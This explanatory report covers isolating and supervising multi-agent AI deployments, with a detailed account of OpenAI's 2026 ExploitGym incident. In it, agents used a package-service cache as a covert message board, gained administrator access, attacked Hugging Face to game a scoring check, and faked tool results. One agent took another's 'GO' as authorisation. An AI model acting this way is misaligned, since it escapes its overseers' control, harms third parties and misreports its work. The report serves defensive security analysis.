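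The perfect result on legitimate jobs depends on when labels are upgraded. In these tests, an issue's label changed from "untrusted" to "derived" once the agent had summarised it. The new label doesn't make the text safe, because a summary can repeat a malicious instruction. The company is protected because "derived" still rules out arbitrary commands and network access.

That restriction would cause a problem at the example company. Suppose the editing assistant reads a customer's ticket and proposes a fix, which a developer approves. The fixed code would carry the "derived" label, and after reading it, the release agent couldn't connect to the network to publish it. The company would need another step to check the code and improve its label, and the arrangement's value would then depend on that check.

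### How the layers work together

ActiveSecHarness combines these labels with most of the layers described earlier. Before an agent's action runs, the software:

1. checks that the agent's token is genuine, current and broad enough, with tokens that can only become narrower as agents delegate;
2. confirms that the tool's code hasn't changed since somebody registered it;
3. checks whether the session's labels allow this type of action;
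4. checks whether the action would complete a forbidden combination, taking into account what other agents left in the files; and
5. applies specific checks to files, archives, network addresses and credentials.

The software then runs the action with limited resources and without inherited secrets, and searches the output for secrets before recording the result. There are also trap files, which no legitimate task should need. If an agent touches one, or even asks for its details, the software revokes that agent's token and every related token. An innocent search of a whole folder might therefore shut down a group of agents.

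Hegelich and colleagues tested the individual checks on 132 attacks and 120 normal actions.

| Method | Attacks blocked | Normal actions blocked | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden text patterns | 58 of 132 | 0 of 120 | 0.007 ms |
| Small AI model as judge | 132 of 132 | 118 of 120 | 142 ms |
| ActiveSecHarness, before corrections | 124 of 132 | 0 of 120 | 0.03 ms |
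| ActiveSecHarness, after five new rules | 132 of 132 | 0 of 120 | 0.03 ms |

The system's 94% success rate before corrections is a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar attacks than its perfect score, which came after the researchers added rules for the attacks it had missed. Three of the eight misses were harmless because the agent could only print the malicious text. The other five were real gaps, including an unprotected cloud password and active scripts inside documents.

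The comparison with an AI judge is rather unfair, as the researchers largely acknowledge, because the judge was a very small model (4 billion parameters) with a simple instruction to block or allow. A stronger model would probably block far less normal work, though it would still be much slower than fixed checks. More importantly, the researchers tested prepared descriptions of actions, not live agents pursuing a task. The results show that the checks can be fast and that they recognised these examples, but not how often an agent would get stuck or what an attacker who knew the rules could do.

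### The example company after isolation

At the example company, each measure removes a different link.

| Measure | Link it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine for each system | Direct access to another system's processes and private files | Every resource that the systems still share, including the cache |
| Separate build caches | The triage agent's influence on the contents of releases and on the files used in the editing assistant's tests | Tickets and labels |
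| Settings outside the source repository | The editing assistant's ability to change the other agents' settings | Code changes that a developer approves |
| A network allowlist for the triage agent | None between the three systems, but a misled agent can contact fewer outside addresses | Instructions that arrive in a ticket |
| A proxy for the publishing credential | None between the three systems, but nobody can copy the credential from the release agent | Releases that the agent publishes in the normal way |
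| A component that passes on only a fixed set of labels | Free text from the triage agent to the release agent | Delays caused by an "urgent" label |

Separating the caches makes the biggest difference. The triage agent gets its own cache, and only builds from approved source code can write to the release cache. The triage agent may still read the release cache, so it doesn't have to rebuild everything. But if the release cache deletes its least recently used files, the agent can influence which files are kept by reading them.

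The earlier calculation of effective authority would still add "publish" after this change, because of the labels. To show the difference, the company can split "publish" into choosing what a release contains and deciding when it goes out, and count only the part the triage agent can influence.

Before the change, the triage agent's effective authority is

*E*(triage) = {read source code, read cache, write cache, read tickets, label tickets, **change release contents**, delay releases}.

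Afterwards it is

*E*(triage) = {read source code, read release cache, read triage cache, write triage cache, read tickets, label tickets, delay releases}.

A stranger who misleads the triage agent can no longer use it to put a tampered file into the program, provided that no triage job can write to the release cache under another identity. But the stranger might still repeatedly get tickets marked urgent and hold up releases for weeks. Removing the link between urgent labels and releases would prevent this and bring the two agents closer to noninterference, but genuine emergencies would then no longer stop a release. As a compromise, an urgent label could delay a release for a few hours, after which a person has to decide whether to proceed.

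A stranger's ticket can also affect a release without the triage agent, if a developer asks the editing assistant to fix the problem the ticket describes and then approves a bad edit. The company can't close this route without also stopping genuine fixes from reaching customers.

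## Why have isolated agents still influenced one another?

Even if the example company gave its triage agent and release agent separate virtual machines and build caches, both might download outside software libraries through the same internal service. If one agent can change something in that service and the other can see the change, information can pass between them.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described this difficulty for a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The *confinement problem* is how to run the program so that it can't pass the data to its owner. Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups:

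- *Storage channels* are anything the system stores that the program can change and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- *Covert channels* are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

A program can leak data even if it is only allowed to read files. Many systems stop anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open. The owner can therefore get one bit of information by trying to write to the file, since the result shows whether the program has it open.

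Total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, would prevent such leaks, but Lampson considers it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposes instead that any program a confined program calls must either be confined too or be one the customer trusts not to leak. A service that stores packages for many sandboxes is hard to confine because its job is to keep things and hand them out again, so it has to be trustworthy. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI found that one of its services was not trustworthy.

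### How a package service became a message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. The sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, because the agents sometimes needed to install software.

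*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. It was written by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. But Artifactory, through which the agents fetched packages, didn't separate its users' activity, so an agent could see which packages others were fetching.

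On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realised that it could ask those other agents for help by creating folders in the service's cache whose names were messages. It needed only permission to install packages. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. These agents broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

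OpenAI's agents had not agreed on a code beforehand, as Lampson's sender and receiver do. But many ran on the same model and had similar tasks, and newcomers usually understood the messages immediately.

The agents also reached the internet through the package service. The service had internet access so that it could fetch packages, but the agents found flaws that let them use this access for other purposes, making the service a confused deputy.

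#### What the agents gained from the board

The agents did most of their joint work to cheat on the test. They could already work out the hidden strings, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the strings. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scoring software. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the strings they already had would have passed.

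The board let agents continue one another's work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger remaining budget. The newer agent then organised hundreds of others, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to it. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the rest, which an isolated agent would have had no reason to do.

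Messages could also override an agent's own judgement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems went beyond its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, though no person had approved it. Some other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part, but they were a minority. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. That rate doesn't apply to agents in general, because most of these had found the board while looking for ways to cheat.

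Some of the interference happened without messages. In early July, before this board existed, agents used the package service so heavily that it went down. From 9 July, agents tried to plant an altered copy of a trusted software image in the service's cache, much like the tampered file in the example company's build cache. They succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the altered copy.

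#### How reliable are these findings?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made several errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time. The researchers saw no sign of deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked tool results, apparently as small tests.

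The figures for messages and participants are probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, which depended more on the AI analysis. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July but focused almost entirely on the last week. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's own response. Most of the evidence on how the channel first appeared and was finally closed therefore comes from OpenAI.

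### Who shared the service, and how did OpenAI close the channel?

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Until early July, many research jobs shared an Artifactory credential by design, and both training runs and evaluations left messages in Artifactory. OpenAI describes these as separate workloads and runs but doesn't identify the research teams behind them, so the incident doesn't show that one team's agents influenced another's.

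The channel also connected agents that ran at different times. On 19 July, agents on another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the cache and used it to regain administrator access to the service.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem sooner.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note in the package service, asking for a missing file | No known response |
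| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance was still not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation that was using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The service went down, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | Rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and removed the shared credential from new jobs |
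| 7–8 July | Evaluations resumed, and a new board appeared within about a day | No known response |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the service | Stopped the evaluations, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and cut the sandboxes off from the service |

The repair in early July dealt with a stolen privilege and a shared login. One sandbox could still write something another could read, so the agents found a different place to write. The second board lasted twelve days, and the alert that led to its closure concerned accounts rather than messages. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment, and says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk sandboxes can reach.

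### Which services still connect separate sandboxes?

Ordinary deployments have many services that could carry information in the same way.

| Shared service | What one agent can change | How another might observe it | How to narrow the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package service or build cache | Files, names and the record of recent downloads | Browsing or fetching packages | Give each sandbox a fixed copy, prepared in advance |
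| Tickets, wikis and shared documents | Text | Searching for information about its task | Separate the spaces, and label text that an agent wrote |
| Source repository | Files, branch names and descriptions of changes | Reading the project's history | Show each agent only the branches it needs |
| Logs and error reports | The text of an error message | Investigating a failure | Let agents write to logs but not read them |
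| Web proxy | Stored pages and addresses | Requesting the same page | Keep a separate store for each sandbox |
| Job queue | Names, order and number of jobs | Checking the queue | Show each agent only its own jobs |
| Processors and disks | How busy they are | Noticing that its own work has slowed down | Reserve a fixed share for each sandbox |

The last row is a covert channel in Lampson's terms, and the others are mainly storage channels. Read-only access wouldn't always close them, since fetching a package can leave a trace that other agents see. Giving each sandbox its own fixed copy of the packages avoids this, but it takes more storage and causes some delay when an agent needs a package nobody anticipated.

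Agents can also communicate through a service that the company doesn't own. In a separate case, Mint reports that researchers found agents they linked to OpenAI using a public German-language wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits from May 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites in this way and said that its disclosure practices had to expand.

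A company can check for the simplest channels by writing a harmless marker to each service from one sandbox and searching for it from another. This partial version of the noninterference test finds only the channels that somebody thinks to try, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Where closing a channel is impractical, Lampson suggests limiting how much information it can carry. At one bit a minute, a 731 MB file, the size of one private dataset that an agent downloaded during the incident, would take about 11,000 years to send. A 128-bit secret key would take just over two hours, and a one-bit "go" signal would take a minute. A capacity limit therefore protects large collections of data much better than passwords, and it hardly restricts coordination. Agents that run for days also have far more time to use a slow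 channel than a program that finishes in seconds.

### How far does the case apply to business agents?

Several features of the incident made the agents unusually inclined to communicate. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it ran the test without many of its usual safeguards. Some agents had budgets large enough to work for days. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. A business agent with a small budget and a job it can finish has much less reason to look for help.

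In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the safeguards in its commercial products (instructions and surrounding software) could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for ordinary customers, but the tests measured break-ins, and agents can influence one another without breaking into anything, for example by leaving a note in a shared folder.

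The early messages also came from fairly ordinary work. The agent that left the note on 12 May was looking for a protein database file it couldn't reach. Other agents later found such notes and added their own. OpenAI says these channels often began when an agent saved a note for itself and another agent found it. Business agents also save notes all the time and often run into missing files. Wijk and colleagues say improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

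Suppose a sales agent doesn't have permission to open a spreadsheet of customer discounts, so it leaves a note in a shared folder asking for the file. A finance agent with permission reads the note and saves a copy there to help. This takes only two agents, neither of which has exploited a flaw, and their sandboxes could be working perfectly. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues studied business deployments, so their figures don't measure how often this happens.

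Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that relying only on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. That argument applies most clearly to agents actively looking for a way out. An agent that leaves a note only because a shared folder is convenient may not look for another channel if the folder is removed. Closing obvious channels should therefore help more in an ordinary business than it did at OpenAI in early July.

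It also helps to remove an agent's reason for asking other agents for help. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising impossible tasks and stopping safely. A company can do something similar without training a model, by giving each agent an approved way to report a missing file or permission and then stop. In the spreadsheet example, the request would go to someone who can decide whether the sales agent should have the discounts.

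## How can people supervise systems that need different amounts of supervision?

An agent that refers a decision to a person needs a rule for what to do when that person and an automatic system give it opposite instructions. The crew of a Tupolev 154 passenger plane faced this problem on the night of 1 July 2002, shortly before their plane collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two planes died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radar and radio traffic.

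The two planes were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. If two planes come too close, TCAS gives one crew a spoken command to climb and the other a spoken command to descend.

| Time (UTC) | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | – | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
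| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | Crew prepares to descend | – |
| 21:34:56 | – | **TCAS commands a climb, but the crew descends** | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew descends |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it | Still descending |
| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's radio report | Still descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | – | TCAS commands a faster climb | Still descending |
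| 21:35:32 | – | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. But the controller had instructed only one plane and didn't know what TCAS had commanded, while TCAS had coordinated its commands to both planes.

The countries involved disagreed about how much to blame the Tupolev's crew. In a statement that BFU published with the report, Switzerland cites a simulation in which the planes would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands accurately. Russia's statement stresses that the controller had wrongly told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was to their right, when it was to their left. These points are compatible, because following TCAS could have prevented the collision, but the crew had poor information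 for recognising that.

### What a rule of precedence requires

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended an international rule that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The rule gives TCAS priority in one situation, where TCAS can coordinate both planes within seconds and the controller may not be able to. It doesn't imply that automatic systems should generally have priority over people.

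The investigation also shows why writing down such a rule is not enough.

| Requirement | What happened in aviation | Equivalent at the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the same rule | International and national rules were incomplete and partly contradictory | Every agent and developer treats a "stop" in the same way |
| The person who is overruled finds out | The controller depended on a radio report, which came 23 seconds after the command | The developer immediately sees that a check has blocked a release |
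| People practise the conflict | BFU called for simulator training in TCAS manoeuvres | The team rehearses a blocked release |
| People keep to the rule under pressure | In 2011, a crew followed TCAS only at first | The software enforces the rule where it can |

*Final Report no. 2165*, by the Swiss accident investigators (SAIB), covers the 2011 case, which involved an Airbus and a small business jet over Switzerland. According to a summary on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), one crew switched from the TCAS commands to the controller's instructions, and the planes came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

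Differences between national rules also mattered. In a case study of the Überlingen accident, James Albright notes that US regulations already required pilots to put TCAS first. A rule that only some participants follow can be dangerous, because complementary commands work best when both sides obey them.

Suppose a developer at the example company orders the release agent to publish a fix just as an automatic check finds a cached file of unknown origin and triggers an order to stop. The company could decide that a stop always wins until a named person lifts it. That is easier for software than for a plane, because a release can usually wait. But a stranger who can trigger false stops could hold up releases, and if attackers are already using the hole that the fix closes, waiting is more dangerous than releasing it. The rule therefore has to specify who can override a stop and what they must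 check first. Another agent's message should not count as an override, because an agent can mistake it for authorisation, as one did with another's "GO" in OpenAI's incident.

Rules about which instruction takes precedence help only when two instructions visibly conflict. Often the systems in a mixed deployment receive no conflicting instructions, and a person approves only one part of what they do together.

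### What an approval does not cover

When a developer at the example company approves an edit, the screen shows a change to the source code. If the release agent runs that night, it sends the approved change to customers without further approval. The developer may have expected a colleague to test it first.

The developer may also see only half of a joint action. Suppose the editing assistant proposes that the program read its update server's address from a settings file instead of having it built in. The developer approves this sensible change. Meanwhile, the triage agent builds an old version to investigate a complaint and leaves that version's settings file in the cache. The file contains an address that the company gave up years ago. The release agent combines the new code with the old file and publishes the result, so customers' programs look for updates at an address that a stranger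 could register.

A more careful review of the edit would probably not have caught this, because the edit was fine. Nobody reviewed the settings file or how the edit would interact with it.

For teams of agents, the Department of War recommends that people approve the outcome instead of every action. Before the work starts, people define the expected result and the conditions for stopping. They also review the coordinating agent's plan, and later judge what the team produced. The coordinating agent makes this practical by collecting the results in one summary. The example company has no such agent, so its release software would have to assemble the summary from the source changes since the last release, the origin of each cached file, and the labels that affected the timing. A person could then approve the release as a whole.

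If nobody is available at night, the company can hold the release until morning or agree in advance on a fixed condition for releasing without a person's approval. For example, the release agent might publish on its own only if every cached file came from a build of approved source code. That condition would have prevented the old settings file from being published.

The department also warns against using a product's appearance to judge whether approval is needed. A coding tool on a developer's screen can run tasks in the background, where the developer may not be watching, so those tasks need the same review points as the tasks of an agent on a build server.

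Accountability is harder to assign when an approval covers only part of the result. The department holds the person who reviews AI-generated work accountable for it. At the example company, that rule would blame the developer for a settings file that never appeared on the screen. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software that restricts access between systems, would instead make the business leader who approved the use of an agent responsible for its outcomes, and the security chief responsible for its limits. This suits a mixed deployment better because it also covers agents whose work nobody reviews. But if different leaders approved the triage agent and the release agent, the company would also need to make somebody responsible for the connection between them.

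### How much can one person review?

Adding approval steps uses up reviewers' time. If *N* agents each make *r* requests an hour, and a person needs *m* minutes for each review, the work that arrives every hour is

*N* × *r* × *m* minutes.

The table uses hypothetical figures of 6 requests an hour from each agent and an average of 2 minutes per review. The waiting times come from a standard queueing model in which one person does nothing but review, requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others.

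| Agents | Requests per hour | Review work per hour | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 3 | 18 | 36 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 24 | 48 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 30 | 60 minutes | Keeps growing |
| 10 | 60 | 120 minutes | Keeps growing |

With four agents, the reviewer still has 12 free minutes an hour on average, but requests wait four times as long as a review takes, while the information behind them gets older. In practice the queue would eventually stop growing, because agents that are waiting for approval make no new requests, but then the company is paying for idle agents. A reviewer who tried to keep up with ten agents would have one minute for each request, half the time a review takes.

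Supervision can also fail at particular moments even when the average workload is low. The Zurich controller had only three planes to handle, and his colleague had gone to rest because traffic was light. But the third plane was on a different radio frequency and handled from an adjacent workstation. During the last five minutes, he paid more attention to it than to the other two. An automatic alert sounded at 21:35:00, and BFU found that nobody in the control room noticed it. A developer who is reviewing edits when an overnight release fails has a similar problem, because the supervised and unsupervised systems need attention at the same time.

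The Department of War warns that human approval becomes "compliance theater" if reviewers can't keep pace with the output. It mainly suggests monitoring the ratio of reviews to outputs. For assistive tools, its implementation guide sets a target of reviewing at least 95% of substantive outputs, but a reviewer could meet that target by clicking "approve" without reading anything. For delegated agents, the guide lists a more useful measure, the share of problematic outputs that reviewers catch. A company could estimate this share by occasionally inserting harmless mistakes among the outputs.

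The evidence that organisations remove approval steps is better than the evidence about how well people use the remaining ones. In the survey that Help Net Security describes, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten organisations would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking its work. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission prompts, which suggests that individual users also remove approval steps. Some of these people may have good reasons, such as a sandbox that makes prompts unnecessary. Neither source measures how carefully anyone reads the remaining prompts.

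Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that reviewers' attention will become the limiting resource, and that permission systems should put saving reviewers' time ahead of saving agents' time. They suggest giving the reviewer a short summary that highlights the riskiest part of the request, with access to the raw data and a way to verify that the summary matches it. Verification matters because an agent under an attacker's influence might write a misleading summary.

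They also suggest letting an agent continue provisionally while its request waits, and undoing the work if the reviewer refuses. This would shorten the delays, but in a mixed deployment another system might use the provisional work before the reviewer decides. If the release agent published a provisional edit, the company couldn't take it back from customers. Provisional work would have to stay where unsupervised agents can't read it.

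### Can a second AI system do the reviewing?

The Department of War recommends having an AI reviewer, which doesn't get tired, check work before it reaches a person. In its example, one agent writes a test plan. A second agent, the "Validator", checks the plan for exposed credentials and inconsistent claims, and flags a test outside the assigned scope. The developer then decides what to use.

Gekker and colleagues accept that AI agents will take over some reviewing, but argue that a second agent is a weaker check than a second person. Security-sensitive organisations often require two people to authorise an action. This works if the second person knows different things and tends to make different mistakes. Two AI models trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, and the same deceptive text may mislead both.

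A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fraction *p* of bad requests, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The fraction that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems and their errors are independent, they both miss only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. Treating two AI reviewers' errors as independent may therefore make them look much safer than they are.

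Gekker and colleagues argue for this view but present no measurements of their own, and some of them work for companies that sell AI security services or tools for monitoring agents. Experiments on attacks partly support their argument. One of the malicious prompts that Lupinacci and colleagues passed between agents worked on every model they tested, so if a company had paired any two of those models, both would have had the same weakness.

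Other experiments, including AgentWorm and AgentAudit, found large differences in how well models resist such malicious instructions. A different model can therefore be a useful check, especially if the first is more easily misled. But these experiments didn't test whether two models reviewing the same work would miss the same faults, so they don't provide a value for *ρ*.

What each reviewer sees probably matters as much as the choice of model. If the second model reads only the first model's summary, it can't tell what the summary left out. If it reads the same malicious ticket, the ticket may mislead it too. Comparing the proposed action with the original task, without seeing the untrusted text, should make it more independent, but then it can't judge whether the action answers the ticket.

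A fixed rule works better when the company can state the condition exactly. Applying the rule "No file from a triage build may enter a release" takes no judgement, and ordinary software can enforce it regardless of how a ticket is worded. Rules fail when someone forgets a case, as Hegelich and colleagues found before they added new rules. A person or a different model may notice such a case. Gekker and colleagues recommend human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proof wherever independence is essential.

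A second reviewer also needs the power to stop the action. The copilot who questioned the Tupolev's descent was right, but he had no official function on that flight and nobody acted on his objection. An AI reviewer's warning may have just as little effect if it is one line in a long report to a busy developer.

### Can anyone see what the agents did?

When approval fails, an organisation needs a record of what happened. In the survey described by Help Net Security, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor, though the only outside expert it quotes is Nandakumara of Illumio.

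Someone can truthfully claim a general view of data access without having a record of every action, so the 35-percentage-point gap doesn't prove that a third of respondents were wrong about their visibility. The 49% figure is also self-reported, and few people discover what is missing from their logs until they have to investigate something. Three-quarters of the organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, so many may already have needed those logs.

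A complete record of each agent's actions can still leave out the connection between two agents. The Department of War recommends that every entry include the original objective, the agent that gave the instruction, and the tool or resource used. In the old settings file case, these entries would show that the triage agent wrote a file while investigating a complaint and that the release agent read the cache while publishing. But the entries would not link the two agents, because the triage agent never instructed the release agent. The release record would also have to list the exact version of each cached file and the job that produced it, so that an investigator could trace the faulty release back to that job.

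The survey also asked respondents for their two main AI controls. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter, even though most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Nandakumara suggests starting with the agent that can reach the most valuable data, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and limiting it to those. That is a practical first step for a single agent, but in a mixed deployment the most urgent agent may be one that can reach something valuable through another system. Ranking agents by direct access would put the example company's release agent first, although strangers can reach the triage agent more easily.

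### Official advice on combining autonomy patterns

The Department of War expects most organisations to run several autonomy patterns at once. It gives some general advice on doing so but has not yet published the operational details. The table compares the department's advice on combined patterns and agent workflows with the evidence from the incidents and experiments.

| Advice | Evidence | Assessment |
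|---|---|---|
| Give each pattern its own trust boundary | Shared services connected supposedly separate systems at Cline and OpenAI | Well supported, if the boundary includes caches and package services |
| Keep one integrated audit trail | Nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got Cline's publishing token | Supported as an aid to investigation; its effect on prevention is untested |
| Use consistent models of human oversight | Inconsistent rules contributed to the Überlingen accident | Supported by analogy for precedence rules; untested for AI systems |
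| Match the strictness of controls to the risk | The argument is plausible, but no experiment compares a mixed arrangement with a uniform one | Untested |
| Start with assistive tools and add autonomy later | Nobody has compared this order with others | Untested |
| Have an AI Validator check work before a person does | Fixed checks performed well in tests; AI reviewers may share blind spots | Supported for exact rules, uncertain for judgement |

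The first and third items can conflict. Separate boundaries and controls suit systems that carry different risks, but a developer who works with three agents may then have to remember three sets of rules about who can stop what. The company can vary how often each agent asks for approval while making "stop" mean the same thing for all of them.

Starting with assistive tools seems sensible because people can learn to review AI output before they delegate more, but the safety of these tools also depends on what happens to their output. At the example company, a cautious introduction of the editing assistant would have gone well until the release agent began publishing approved edits overnight. The department recommends assessing an organisation's readiness before it introduces each pattern. That assessment should also cover the systems already in place, because a new agent can change the effect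 of approvals in those systems.

Other official work covers parts of the problem. The Gradient Institute's report deals with risks between agents, and the unfinished project at NCCoE, part of the US standards institute NIST, addresses agents' identity and authorisation. The Department of War points out that current NIST frameworks, like its own, assume that a person is explicitly accountable at critical decision points. An organisation has to decide who that person is before it can apply such a framework to an agent that starts when an email arrives.
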